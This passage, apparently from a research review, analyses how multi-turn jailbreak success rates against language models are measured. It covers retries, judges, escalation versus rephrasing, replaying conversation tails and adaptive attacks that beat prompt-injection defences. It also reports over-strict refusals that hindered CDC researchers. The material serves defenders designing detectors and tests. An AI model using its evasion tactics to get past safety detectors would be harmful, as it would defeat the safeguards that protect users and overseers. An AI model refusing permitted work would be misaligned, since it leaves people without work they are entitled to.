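The measured gap between two models depends considerably on the attack program. ActorBreaker's success rates against Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B differ by about six points after five turns, while X-Teaming's differ by 34 points.

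Raising the turn limit also increased the success rate. With the same attacker, goals and judge, the program succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna on 22 of the 159 goals (14%) in five turns and on 35 (22%) when it could use ten. The rate reached 33.9% when the program resumed from its best point and dropped earlier messages it no longer needed.

### Retries and the choice of goals

Allowing more attempts can change which attack looks strongest. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, built a benchmark of 10,389 scripted multi-turn attacks and compared it with four earlier collections, running each script up to ten times. One of the earlier collections, RedQueen, consists of conversations made from templates. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a GPT model as judge, the results were:

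| Collection | One attempt | Up to five | Up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedQueen | 38.3% | 78.1% | 89.0% |
| MultiBreak | 69.6% | 84.9% | 88.5% |

MultiBreak looks far more dangerous after one attempt, but the difference disappears after ten. An attacker who can run a script ten times for a few cents would care about the ten-attempt results, while a company worried about curious customers who try once might care more about the one-attempt results. If a paper reports only one of these, readers can't choose the measure that fits their situation.

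Goals vary in difficulty as much as models do. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time for bomb threats and 61.3% for murder. These categories had only 54 and 75 attacks across all 15 models, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a tester could change the overall success rate substantially by changing the mix of categories, with the same attack and model.

Testers also tend to pick attacks that work. Cisco says it balanced broad coverage against prompts with high success rates, and that its results don't estimate how common such failures are in real use. Song and colleagues went further with MultiBreak and kept only scripts that had already succeeded against several models, which partly explains its high success rates. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to expose weaknesses, since cases that models handle easily would waste a developer's time, but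 a 70% success rate on selected scripts doesn't mean that models would answer 70% of harmful requests.

### How much depends on the judge

The largest differences in measured success rates can come from the choice of judge. Song and colleagues ran MultiBreak against a small DeepSeek model and had two models judge the results. The success rate of a single attempt was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, and 26.6% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. On CoSafe, another of the older collections, the success rate against GPT-4.1-mini was 1.9% according to Llama Guard and 55.2% according to GPT-4o-mini.

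People then checked a sample of the verdicts. For the DeepSeek model, Llama Guard's verdicts matched theirs 77% of the time, but it flagged 60% of the answers they considered harmless. The GPT judge's verdicts matched theirs only 13% of the time, and all its errors were harmful answers that it failed to flag. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the GPT judge matched people's verdicts 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Llama Guard. Because the judges' errors vary with the target model, no fixed correction can convert one judge's rates into another's.

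Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, looked at where judges disagree. He ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five goals and three target models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models served as judges. Each independently scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). The median score was the verdict, so a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave it 4 or higher.

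All three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. They disagreed mostly at the bottom of the scale, over whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the subject, which doesn't affect the count of successes. But Owiredu-Ashley also found several rounds in which a single judge would have recorded a false success or missed a real one, and taking the median score prevented both errors. The panel cannot correct a mistake that all three judges share. Each model also judged its own replies, and the experiment was too small to show whether that biased the scores.

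The test was also too small to estimate a success rate. Four successes in 15 conversations is 27%, but a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55% is consistent with that result. Three of the four successes came in response to the first message, so they did not need a second turn.

ADVERSA is more useful for showing how a weak attacker can make a target look strong. Many models refuse to write attacks, and in preliminary runs GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. Owiredu-Ashley trained a Llama model not to refuse, but it still did so three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each refusal used up a round without an attack on Gemini, so Gemini's measured resistance was partly due to the attacker's failure. In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker drifted from its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A tester who looked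 only at the final percentage would have wrongly concluded that the target had withstood 30 turns of attacks.

Cisco's researchers explain little about how attacks were judged successful. They took the success labels from existing test data without rechecking them, and they caution readers not to treat the rates as an absolute measure of harm.

### Why rates from different papers don't form one ranking

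X-Teaming's success rates against Llama-3.3-70B also differ widely between papers, as they did against Llama 3.1 8B. Wei and colleagues measured 80.5%, while Siyuan Li and colleagues measured 47% to 70% for three attackers built on X-Teaming's code. Li and colleagues' rates were lower even though they allowed seven turns instead of five and accepted a score of 4 as success, which would both be expected to raise the rates. Their different benchmark and attacker model may have outweighed these effects, but neither paper includes a comparison that would show whether they did.

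The ranking of target models can also differ between studies. In Cisco's study, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often against Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%) than against GPT-5.2 (23.5%). In ADVERSA, they succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude and one of five with GPT-5.2. A difference of one conversation is no reason to doubt Cisco's result, which comes from a much larger sample. But a table that listed ADVERSA's results as "40%" and "20%" beside Cisco's figures would hide the fact that each is based on only five conversations.

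Comparing models within one study is generally safer than comparing them across studies, but it can still mislead if the judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's, as happened in MultiBreak.

### From a judge's verdict to real help

When a judge scores an attack as a success, it usually means only that the answer looks like what the attacker asked for. Suppose a judge has to decide whether the catalogue entry that the shop's chatbot wrote reveals the spring kettle. The entry describes a 1.7-litre kettle arriving in March, in confident detail, so the judge scores it as a success. But the chatbot could have invented the size, which a judge without access to the stock system can't check. If it did, a rival who relied on the entry would be misled. Or the details could be right but already on the manufacturer's website, in which case the attack gained the rival nothing.

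Reports about biological weapons have the same gap, and it matters far more there. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco's researchers had steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving potentially dangerous answers within five turns. Digital Trends' summary of the investigation, *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, does not include the number of failed attempts, so the finding shows that such attacks can work, but not how often.

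The headline of Constantin (2026), *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, also includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches the highest rate in Cisco's May study, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, across every kind of goal tested. It isn't a success rate for questions about biology, and Grok is not one of the three chatbots named in the article.

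The July investigation looked at conversations in which hundreds of ordinary users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. According to Digital Trends, experts in biology and terrorism examined some of these conversations and found some of the information dangerously accurate. Their assessment is much stronger evidence than a score from another language model, which rarely includes such a check.

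An accurate answer may not help someone cause harm. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to do severe biological harm, though it treated the model as highly capable in this area and added safeguards. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, but experts in the article, which is otherwise critical of the safeguards, also say an attack would require significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

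To measure how much a chatbot's answers help people, researchers would have to compare people who have those answers with similar people who have only ordinary sources, and see how much further the first group gets on a safe substitute task. An attack success rate can't replace that comparison because it could overstate or understate the help. A complete answer may be useless to someone without the skill to act on it, while a partial answer that scores 3 out of 5, and so counts as a failure, might give an expert the one detail they lacked.

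The attack success rate also doesn't measure the harm that refusals cause. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Restrictions like these can only improve Claude's position in a table of attack success rates.

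## Does success come from the order of the turns or the number of attempts?

Earlier messages in a conversation can make an attacker's later request look more reasonable, and every new message is another chance to get an answer. Most published success rates combine these two effects, even though each calls for a different defence. If attacks succeed mainly because earlier turns make later ones more likely to succeed, a detector has to work out where the conversation is heading. If repeated attempts matter more, a company could get much of the same protection by counting refusals and cutting off users who get too many, without having to infer their intent.

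### What repetition can do on its own

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts would cut that to 18%. Halving the success rate of each attempt to 1% would only cut it to 63% if the attacker still had 100 attempts. Against an attack this weak, a strict limit on attempts therefore reduces the risk more than making the model twice as resistant.

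The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. A 2% average could instead mean that attacks always succeed on 2% of goals and never on the rest, in which case 100 attempts would do no better than one. The repeated runs by Song and colleagues fall between these extremes. Retries raised the success rate of RedQueen's scripts from 38.3% with one attempt to 89.0% with ten. The rate would have reached about 99% if the attempts had been independent, but some scripts kept failing.

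Repeated attempts alone can also produce a gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates. Reddy and colleagues reported that AutoAdv succeeded 86% of the time in five turns and 35% in one, and suggested that longer conversations wear down the target's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵), so we can't tell from the two percentages how much the conversation added.

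Song and colleagues made a fairer comparison by allowing one attempt per conversation and one per single message. They had another program write single attacking messages for the same goals, and found that conversations worked more often and that longer ones did better. However, MultiBreak kept only scripts that had already worked, so the comparison favours its conversations unless the single messages were selected the same way.

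### Taking the extra tries away

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five attack programs on the same 159 HarmBench goals with two budgets. The generous budget followed each program's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited one allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Besides Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, they tested Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with small requests and gradually increases them, and Chain of Attack, which steers towards the goal step by step and backtracks when it stalls.

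| Attack | GPT-5, generous budget | GPT-5, limited budget | Average change over four targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +1 point |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | −4 points |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | −20 points |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −23 points |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | −29 points |

The other targets were GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. The three programs that lost the most all rely on abandoning a bad conversation and trying another route, so a good part of their published success came from search. But the limited budget also shortened some conversations, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter conversations from the effect of the loss of restarts.

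Crescendo's results barely changed. A company that limited its users to ten messages would gain little protection from it, and a detector would have to find the attack within those ten messages.

Foot-in-the-Door's stability is less convincing, because each program in the table used its own judge. With the generous budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when Zhang and colleagues required all three judges in the study to agree. A program that stops as soon as a lenient judge marks an attempt as successful rarely needs extra tries, so a larger budget does little to change its measured success rate.

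Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of using repeated runs. One repeated Crescendo's single strategy and relied on random variation in the messages, while the other gave each run a different X-Teaming plan. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly, but both ended at about the same rate.

Both explanations can be right. A well-built conversation raises each attempt's chance of success, and repetition makes it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds. To count attempts, a detector has to keep a record of earlier conversations as well as the current one, although a tally of refusals might be enough.

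### Escalating compared with asking again

The best evidence that order matters comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues kept the length of the conversation roughly constant. They attacked four models on 100 JailbreakBench goals in three ways. The first was a single direct request. In the second, the attacker rephrased the request after each refusal, up to ten times in the same conversation. In the third, called Foot-in-the-Door, the attacker started with safe, related topics and gradually moved to more sensitive ones over at most ten turns.

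The last column of the table gives the highest success rate that ten direct requests could achieve if each began a new conversation. It is calculated from the success rate for one request, assuming that all goals are equally hard, and is not a result from their experiment.

| Target model | One direct request | Up to ten rephrasings | Gradual escalation | Ceiling for ten fresh requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
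| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Escalation beat rephrasing by a wide margin on every target. The number of messages can't explain the gap, because the rephrasing attacker could send just as many.

But rephrasing a request within one conversation is a weak way to retry it, because the earlier refusal stays in the context and probably makes the target more likely to refuse again. Ten independent requests to GPT-4o could have reached a success rate of up to 72%, yet rephrasing reached only 18%. An attacker who opened a new chat after each refusal would succeed between 12% and 72% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't test this, so their result shows that escalation works better than rephrasing in the same conversation, but not how much better it works than starting new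 ones. The size of the gap between escalation and rephrasing also depends on using GPT-4o as the judge, and Foot-in-the-Door is the program whose success rate fell sharply when several judges had to agree.

A detector should easily detect ten versions of one refused request, even if it processes only two or three messages at a time, but it can detect gradual escalation only if it processes the early questions together with the later ones.

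### Shuffling the questions

Li and colleagues tested order more directly with a method that asks a series of warm-up questions, each rated for how malicious it is, and then one of 50 harmful target questions. They compared three versions with the same number of turns. The warm-up questions became steadily more malicious in the first, stayed mild in the second, and were ordered randomly by rating in the third.

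Averaged over seven targets, the attack succeeded 89% of the time with escalating questions, 77% with only mild ones and 60% with shuffled ones. Shuffling lowered the success rate by 72 percentage points on two of the targets, by 34 and 14 points on two others, and by six points or less on the remaining three. With 50 target questions, six points equals three questions, so chance could explain the smallest differences.

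On the two targets where shuffling the turns reduced the attack's success the most, mild questions alone worked as well as escalation. Success against those models may have depended on avoiding an alarming question early on, and the escalation may have added nothing.

The experiment also shows that the order of turns can affect the target even when a detector might not need to read the earlier ones. Li and colleagues list this method among the six that a single message can expose, because the attacker eventually asks the harmful question. The warm-up changes whether the target answers that question, but a separate detector could recognise it without reading the warm-up.

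Another program, ActorAttack, plans several routes to the same goal. In one test, going from one route to five raised the success rate, though each added route helped less than the last. In a separate test, removing the reasoning steps that lead up to the request on each route lowered the success rate by more than the extra routes had raised it, so preparation seems to have mattered more than the number of routes in this program.

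All the target models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are evidence about how such attacks can work, but they don't show how current models respond to escalation or shuffling.

### How much of the conversation does an attack need?

If order matters, an attack should need its early turns. Wei and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by replaying the ends of finished conversations. They sent the attacker's last message, unchanged, in a new conversation and scored the target's new reply. They did the same with the last two messages, the last three, and so on. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score:

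H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Here *v* is the original conversation's score, *ṽₖ* is the score from replaying only the last *k* messages, and *ε* is the largest drop the researchers will tolerate. Dividing *H* by the number of messages in the original conversation gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the attack needed every message.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B, the average ratio of messages needed to messages sent was 0.51, or between two and three messages. A smaller test found averages of about 0.5 to 0.6 for conversations of three or more turns, both for X-Teaming and for the trained attacker TROJail. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's.

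An early turn may be needed only the first time, as in the kitchen shop example. The reply to the customer's third message, about filters, revealed one that fits nothing on sale. Without that answer, the customer wouldn't have known what to ask next. Once they have the filter's name, they can open a new chat, ask what size of kettle takes it, and request the catalogue entry. This takes two messages instead of five, a ratio of 0.4. It works only if the fourth message names the filter, because "that filter" would refer to nothing in a new chat.

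Crescendo relies heavily on references of this kind, and Wei and colleagues didn't measure it, so its attacks may need more of their history. The measured horizons are probably also a little low. Because a target's answers vary between runs, a two-message replay that usually fails sets the horizon at two if it happens to work when tested. Attacks that couldn't be reproduced at any length have no effective horizon, so the average leaves them out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the judge and the tolerance, and that repeated replays would make it more reliable.

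A detector may need more than the last half of a conversation. The effective horizon measures how much history the *target* needs before it will answer, whereas a detector needs enough to recognise the purpose. The shop's chatbot will write the catalogue entry after two messages, but those two look more innocent than all five because they leave out the customer's process of elimination. Wei and colleagues could train the detector TurnGate almost as well with feedback from only the current turn, but TurnGate still read the whole dialogue, so this result doesn't show that a detector can do without the earlier turns.

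Replays also weaken the case for limiting attempts. A limit can make the first success harder to achieve, but the attacker can then reuse or share a short sequence that needs few attempts. The search that produced the sequence may never pass through the detector.

An attacker can also rewrite the whole conversation as a single message. *M2S* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that carefully constructed rewrites worked about as well as the original conversations, and on many models better. This suggests that the content matters more than its division into turns, although the attacker still has to search for the conversation first. Specialised guard models were also vulnerable to the rewritten attacks, so a detector can miss an attack's purpose even when it has all the relevant text.

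### What the added context does inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier on these internal representations to tell harmful text from harmless text. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues trained classifiers this way on single requests and their answers in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), and the classifiers were more than 99% accurate on similar material.

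They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and looked at how the model represented the same final, harmful answer as they varied how much of the preceding conversation they included. As they included more turns, the classifier generally labelled less of the answer as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came between including only the last exchange and including the last two. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same thing, the share labelled harmful rose considerably.

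This is a reason for a detector to examine the answer on its own as well as in context, because the history that gets the target to comply may also cause errors in a check that uses the target's internal representations. Merging the conversation into one message made almost no difference, which fits the *M2S* result.

The evidence is thin because it comes from five attacks on two versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the classifier may be detecting some other difference between conversations and single requests. Tang, Yan and colleagues, in *GRAF* (2025), found only a slight shift in the same direction on 157 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

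Some results from a more recent study point the other way. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) compared harmful and harmless conversations in three models of similar size, using Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. The two kinds became easier to tell apart as the conversation went on. Separation was best with the full history and generally worse when they removed the history or compressed it into one message. The signal for harmfulness was only weakly related to the signal for whether the attack succeeded, so a model may register that a conversation is harmful and answer anyway, though they didn't test causation.

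The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's answer, using classifiers trained on single requests. Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message, and got their clearest results from measures trained on whole conversations. The warning signs may plausibly be present in a long conversation but look different from those in a single harmful request. That would also help explain why GradSafe, which compares messages with openly harmful requests, did worse when given more of the conversation.

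Husieva and Alvarez offer a simpler explanation for part of their result: later messages state the harmful purpose more openly. If so, some of the improvement comes from waiting until the attack is more obvious, and a detector that waits may be too late to stop the answer. But the current message can't explain the whole result, since removing the history generally made separation worse.

These results support giving a detector the full conversation if it was trained on conversations. However, a measure that Husieva and Alvarez derived from one attack program usually worked best on that program, and measures transferred less well to or from X-Teaming than between Crescendo and ActorAttack. A detector trained only on Crescendo could therefore miss an X-Teaming attack even when given every turn.

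## What must a defence assume about an attacker who adapts to it?

An attacker who knows which attacks a developer used to train a detector can choose a different one. The standard assumption in computer security is that the attacker knows how the defence works. Researchers usually trace this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even after the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to remain secret.

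The attacker also chooses second, because a company has to settle on a detector before releasing it, and attackers can then probe it for as long as they like. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, add that a test shouldn't limit the attacker to a small computing budget, because the aim is to learn whether the defence works at all. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as ciphers do. But breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can supply, and a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day doesn't meet that standard.

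Suppose the kitchen shop replaces its message-by-message filter with a detector that reads the last three messages together. The shop tests the detector on old transcripts in which customers worked out the spring kettle, and it catches nearly all of them. A customer who knows about the three-message window can ask about delivery times and opening hours between the real questions, so that no three messages in a row show the pattern. The old transcripts don't include this tactic because those customers had no such detector to evade.

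### Testing new defences on old attacks

According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers now commonly evaluate a defence on a fixed set of prompts that once worked against some earlier model. Such a test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, and failing it is informative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses publicly circulating prompts on the grounds that a defence that can't stop those can't be expected to stop stronger attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because every attack in the set is older than the defence and the developer may have trained on similar ones.

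Some papers state how much they assume the attacker knows. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which screens the text of prompts, distinguishes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, one who knows that some defence is present, and one who knows its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they cover only the first kind, and the paper claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. *AISA* (2026) assumes the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and describes copying ready-made prompts from online forums as the most common case. That is probably true of most people who try a jailbreak, but it leaves out the few who would put real work into one.

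"Adaptive" can mean two things. In security, an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. *SelfGrader* (2026) applies the word to attacks that use the target model's feedback to write new candidates, and limits one of them to 200 queries per target. GOAT and X-Teaming are also adaptive in this second sense because they react to every reply, but neither needs to know that a detector exists.

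The "adaptive, multiturn attackers" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are adaptive in the weaker sense. They probe the model and adjust over several turns, but OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers. The results therefore measure how well the model itself refuses, and don't show whether an attacker could get past the classifiers.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Two aim to stop jailbreaks. The other ten aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a calendar invitation, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

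All the attacks follow one loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how well each does against the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates its approach before proposing more. This resembles the loop behind multi-turn attacks, except that the score now reflects the model and its defence together, so the attacker learns to get past both. The researchers ran the loop in four ways:

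- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would bring the goal closer. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacker model trains against the defended system. It gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per task, and it has the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.
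- In search, a language model rewrites the best candidates so far, and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The search stops after at most 800 queries.
- People competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with more than 500 participants and 40 challenges.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported were mostly near zero. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98% of goals against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist harmful requests. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automated attackers sometimes scored highly without achieving the goal.

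The next table gives their search results for defences against prompt injection, all protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark, AgentDojo. The median number of queries is for successful searches only.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
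| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect when tested only on the fixed attack. PIGuard also held up best against the search attack, but the system completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it than without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its remaining protection if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

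Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% of the time with the paper and the code. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from being able to try attacks and see the results.

Some features of the study favour the attacker. The search against the four detectors received each detector's confidence score, which commercial products normally hide, though users can usually tell when they have been blocked. The researchers also left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would fail by design in most of the scenarios. The search was less effective against GPT-5 Mini, succeeding 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Even without a defence, that model had resisted the fixed attack every time, but the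 search succeeded in 75% of cases.

People did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, even though contestants didn't know which defences they might be facing. The search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Among contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, only slightly more than the search.

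### Defences that remember

None of the 12 defences tracked a user's conversation. MELON comes closest, but it compares two runs of the same task rather than tracking how a user's questions develop. The study's 90% is therefore not an estimate of how often an adaptive attacker would beat a conversation-level detector. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a recent study of long-conversation attacks, also leaves testing against a defence built for multi-turn attacks to future work.

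The attacker's loop of trying an attack, seeing the result and adjusting does carry over, because any detector that blocks some conversations and lets others through gives the attacker feedback to optimise against. But the attacker has to search for a weakness, and a detector that stores earlier messages might detect that search, which could help the defender.

Researchers have tried this with image classifiers. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers can find those changes by submitting many nearly identical photographs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that keeps a history of past queries. It turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and calculates

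d = average distance from the new image to the *k* most similar images in the history.

If *d* falls below a threshold, the detector concludes that someone is making small adjustments to one picture.

After a detection, the provider can block the account, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes. The attacker then has to open another to continue. The detector clears its history after each detection and needs *k* + 1 queries before it can detect again, so an attack of *Q* queries triggers at most *Q*/(*k* + 1) detections. With *k* set to 50, an attacker making 10,000 queries could lose up to 196 accounts.

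Chen and colleagues also devised query blinding, an attack on their own approach. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a rival detector, found that Chen and colleagues' 2019 detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, leaving it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as little as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Later attacks adapted to detectors of this type and weakened them, and *AdvQDet* (2024) describes all the existing ones as having a poor trade-off.

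Conversations are harder to defend than images in one respect, because gradual escalation doesn't leave a trail of near-copies. Repeated versions of one request do, much like the image attacks, but a similarity check would not flag the shop customer's five questions.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

Real attackers have limited budgets. Providers charge for use, limit how fast a customer can send messages, and ban accounts. A defence that a specialist can beat in a day might still stop nearly everyone else, yet it would fail a test that ignores these limits.

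Bans can make a large difference even when the detector is mediocre. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account banned (invented numbers). Without bans, the attacker needs 250 attempts on average, which might cost a few dollars. With them, the chance that an account succeeds before the provider bans it is

0.4 / (0.4 + 10) ≈ 4%,

so the attacker needs about 26 accounts on average. If each one requires a new phone number and payment card, many people would give up.

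The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gives some support to this argument. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of contestants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so a success took roughly 28 times as many submissions. But for GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, the success rate was no lower with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%).

The best-known figures on the effort an attack takes come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. Both were vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took over seven hours and required a new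 attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

More recent tests suggest that the best-defended systems take similar effort to break. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's account. These tests covered hacking, while the seven-hour figure was for biological misuse, so comparing them doesn't show whether defences have become stronger or weaker since 2025.

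The protection also varies by type of harm and by provider. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across providers, the time for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

### Who pays, and how often?

Relying on attacker effort is risky because these hours measure the work of finding a jailbreak, which an attacker does only once. Seven hours spread over 1,000 harmful requests comes to about 25 seconds each. The attacker can also pass the jailbreak to people who could never have found it. The replays by Wei and colleagues showed that multi-turn attacks can be reused too.

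Attackers can also automate the search. The UK AI Security Institute's red team already uses software that sends thousands of automated prompts, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A search that takes seven hours of expert time may therefore need much less once someone automates what the expert did.

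An attacker who doesn't mind which model answers can also switch to the one that costs least to jailbreak. The nonprofit FAR.AI compared these costs for four models in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each model. Finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of $14,200 on each.

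For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the measured cost of an attack also depends heavily on who measures it. FAR.AI's combinations of known techniques never worked on it, while the government's experts had found new attacks on GPT-5.6 within hours. Some of the difference may come from timing, because OpenAI says it had dealt with the reported attacks before release. But OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A developer who quoted only the $14,200 would greatly overstate what an expert needs to spend.

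Stronger defences can also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI says this can happen with GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking, which it says block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. A defender can limit this disruption by reserving the strictest treatment for suspicious accounts, as OpenAI says it does with GPT-6 Astra.

Making attacks harder is a good reason to deploy an imperfect detector, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attackers. The institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems give society time to prepare before others can cheaply reproduce the same capabilities. Neither argument justifies testing a detector only on old attacks. A company that claims its detector makes attacks difficult needs to know how much effort the easiest successful attack takes,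 and it can find out only by having someone try to reduce that effort.

### A test for a conversation-level detector

A fair test would give the attacker these advantages and still produce numbers that other people can compare. It could run as follows.

1. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Before any attack begins, the developer chooses an acceptable rate, sets the detector's threshold to meet it on real, harmless conversations, and leaves the threshold alone. Otherwise the developer could stop every attack by flagging nearly everyone.
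2. **Tell the attacker about the detector.** The attacker gets a full description and preferably the code. A second run without this information would show how much the defence depends on secrecy.
3. **Optimise the attack against the detector and the target together.** At a minimum, the attacker sees each reply and whether the detector blocked it. Testers should include skilled people as well as software, since each may find attacks that the other misses.
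4. **Allow fresh conversations.** The attacker can start again, return to an earlier turn if the product's interface permits it, and reuse what worked. If users can easily open new accounts, the attacker can too.
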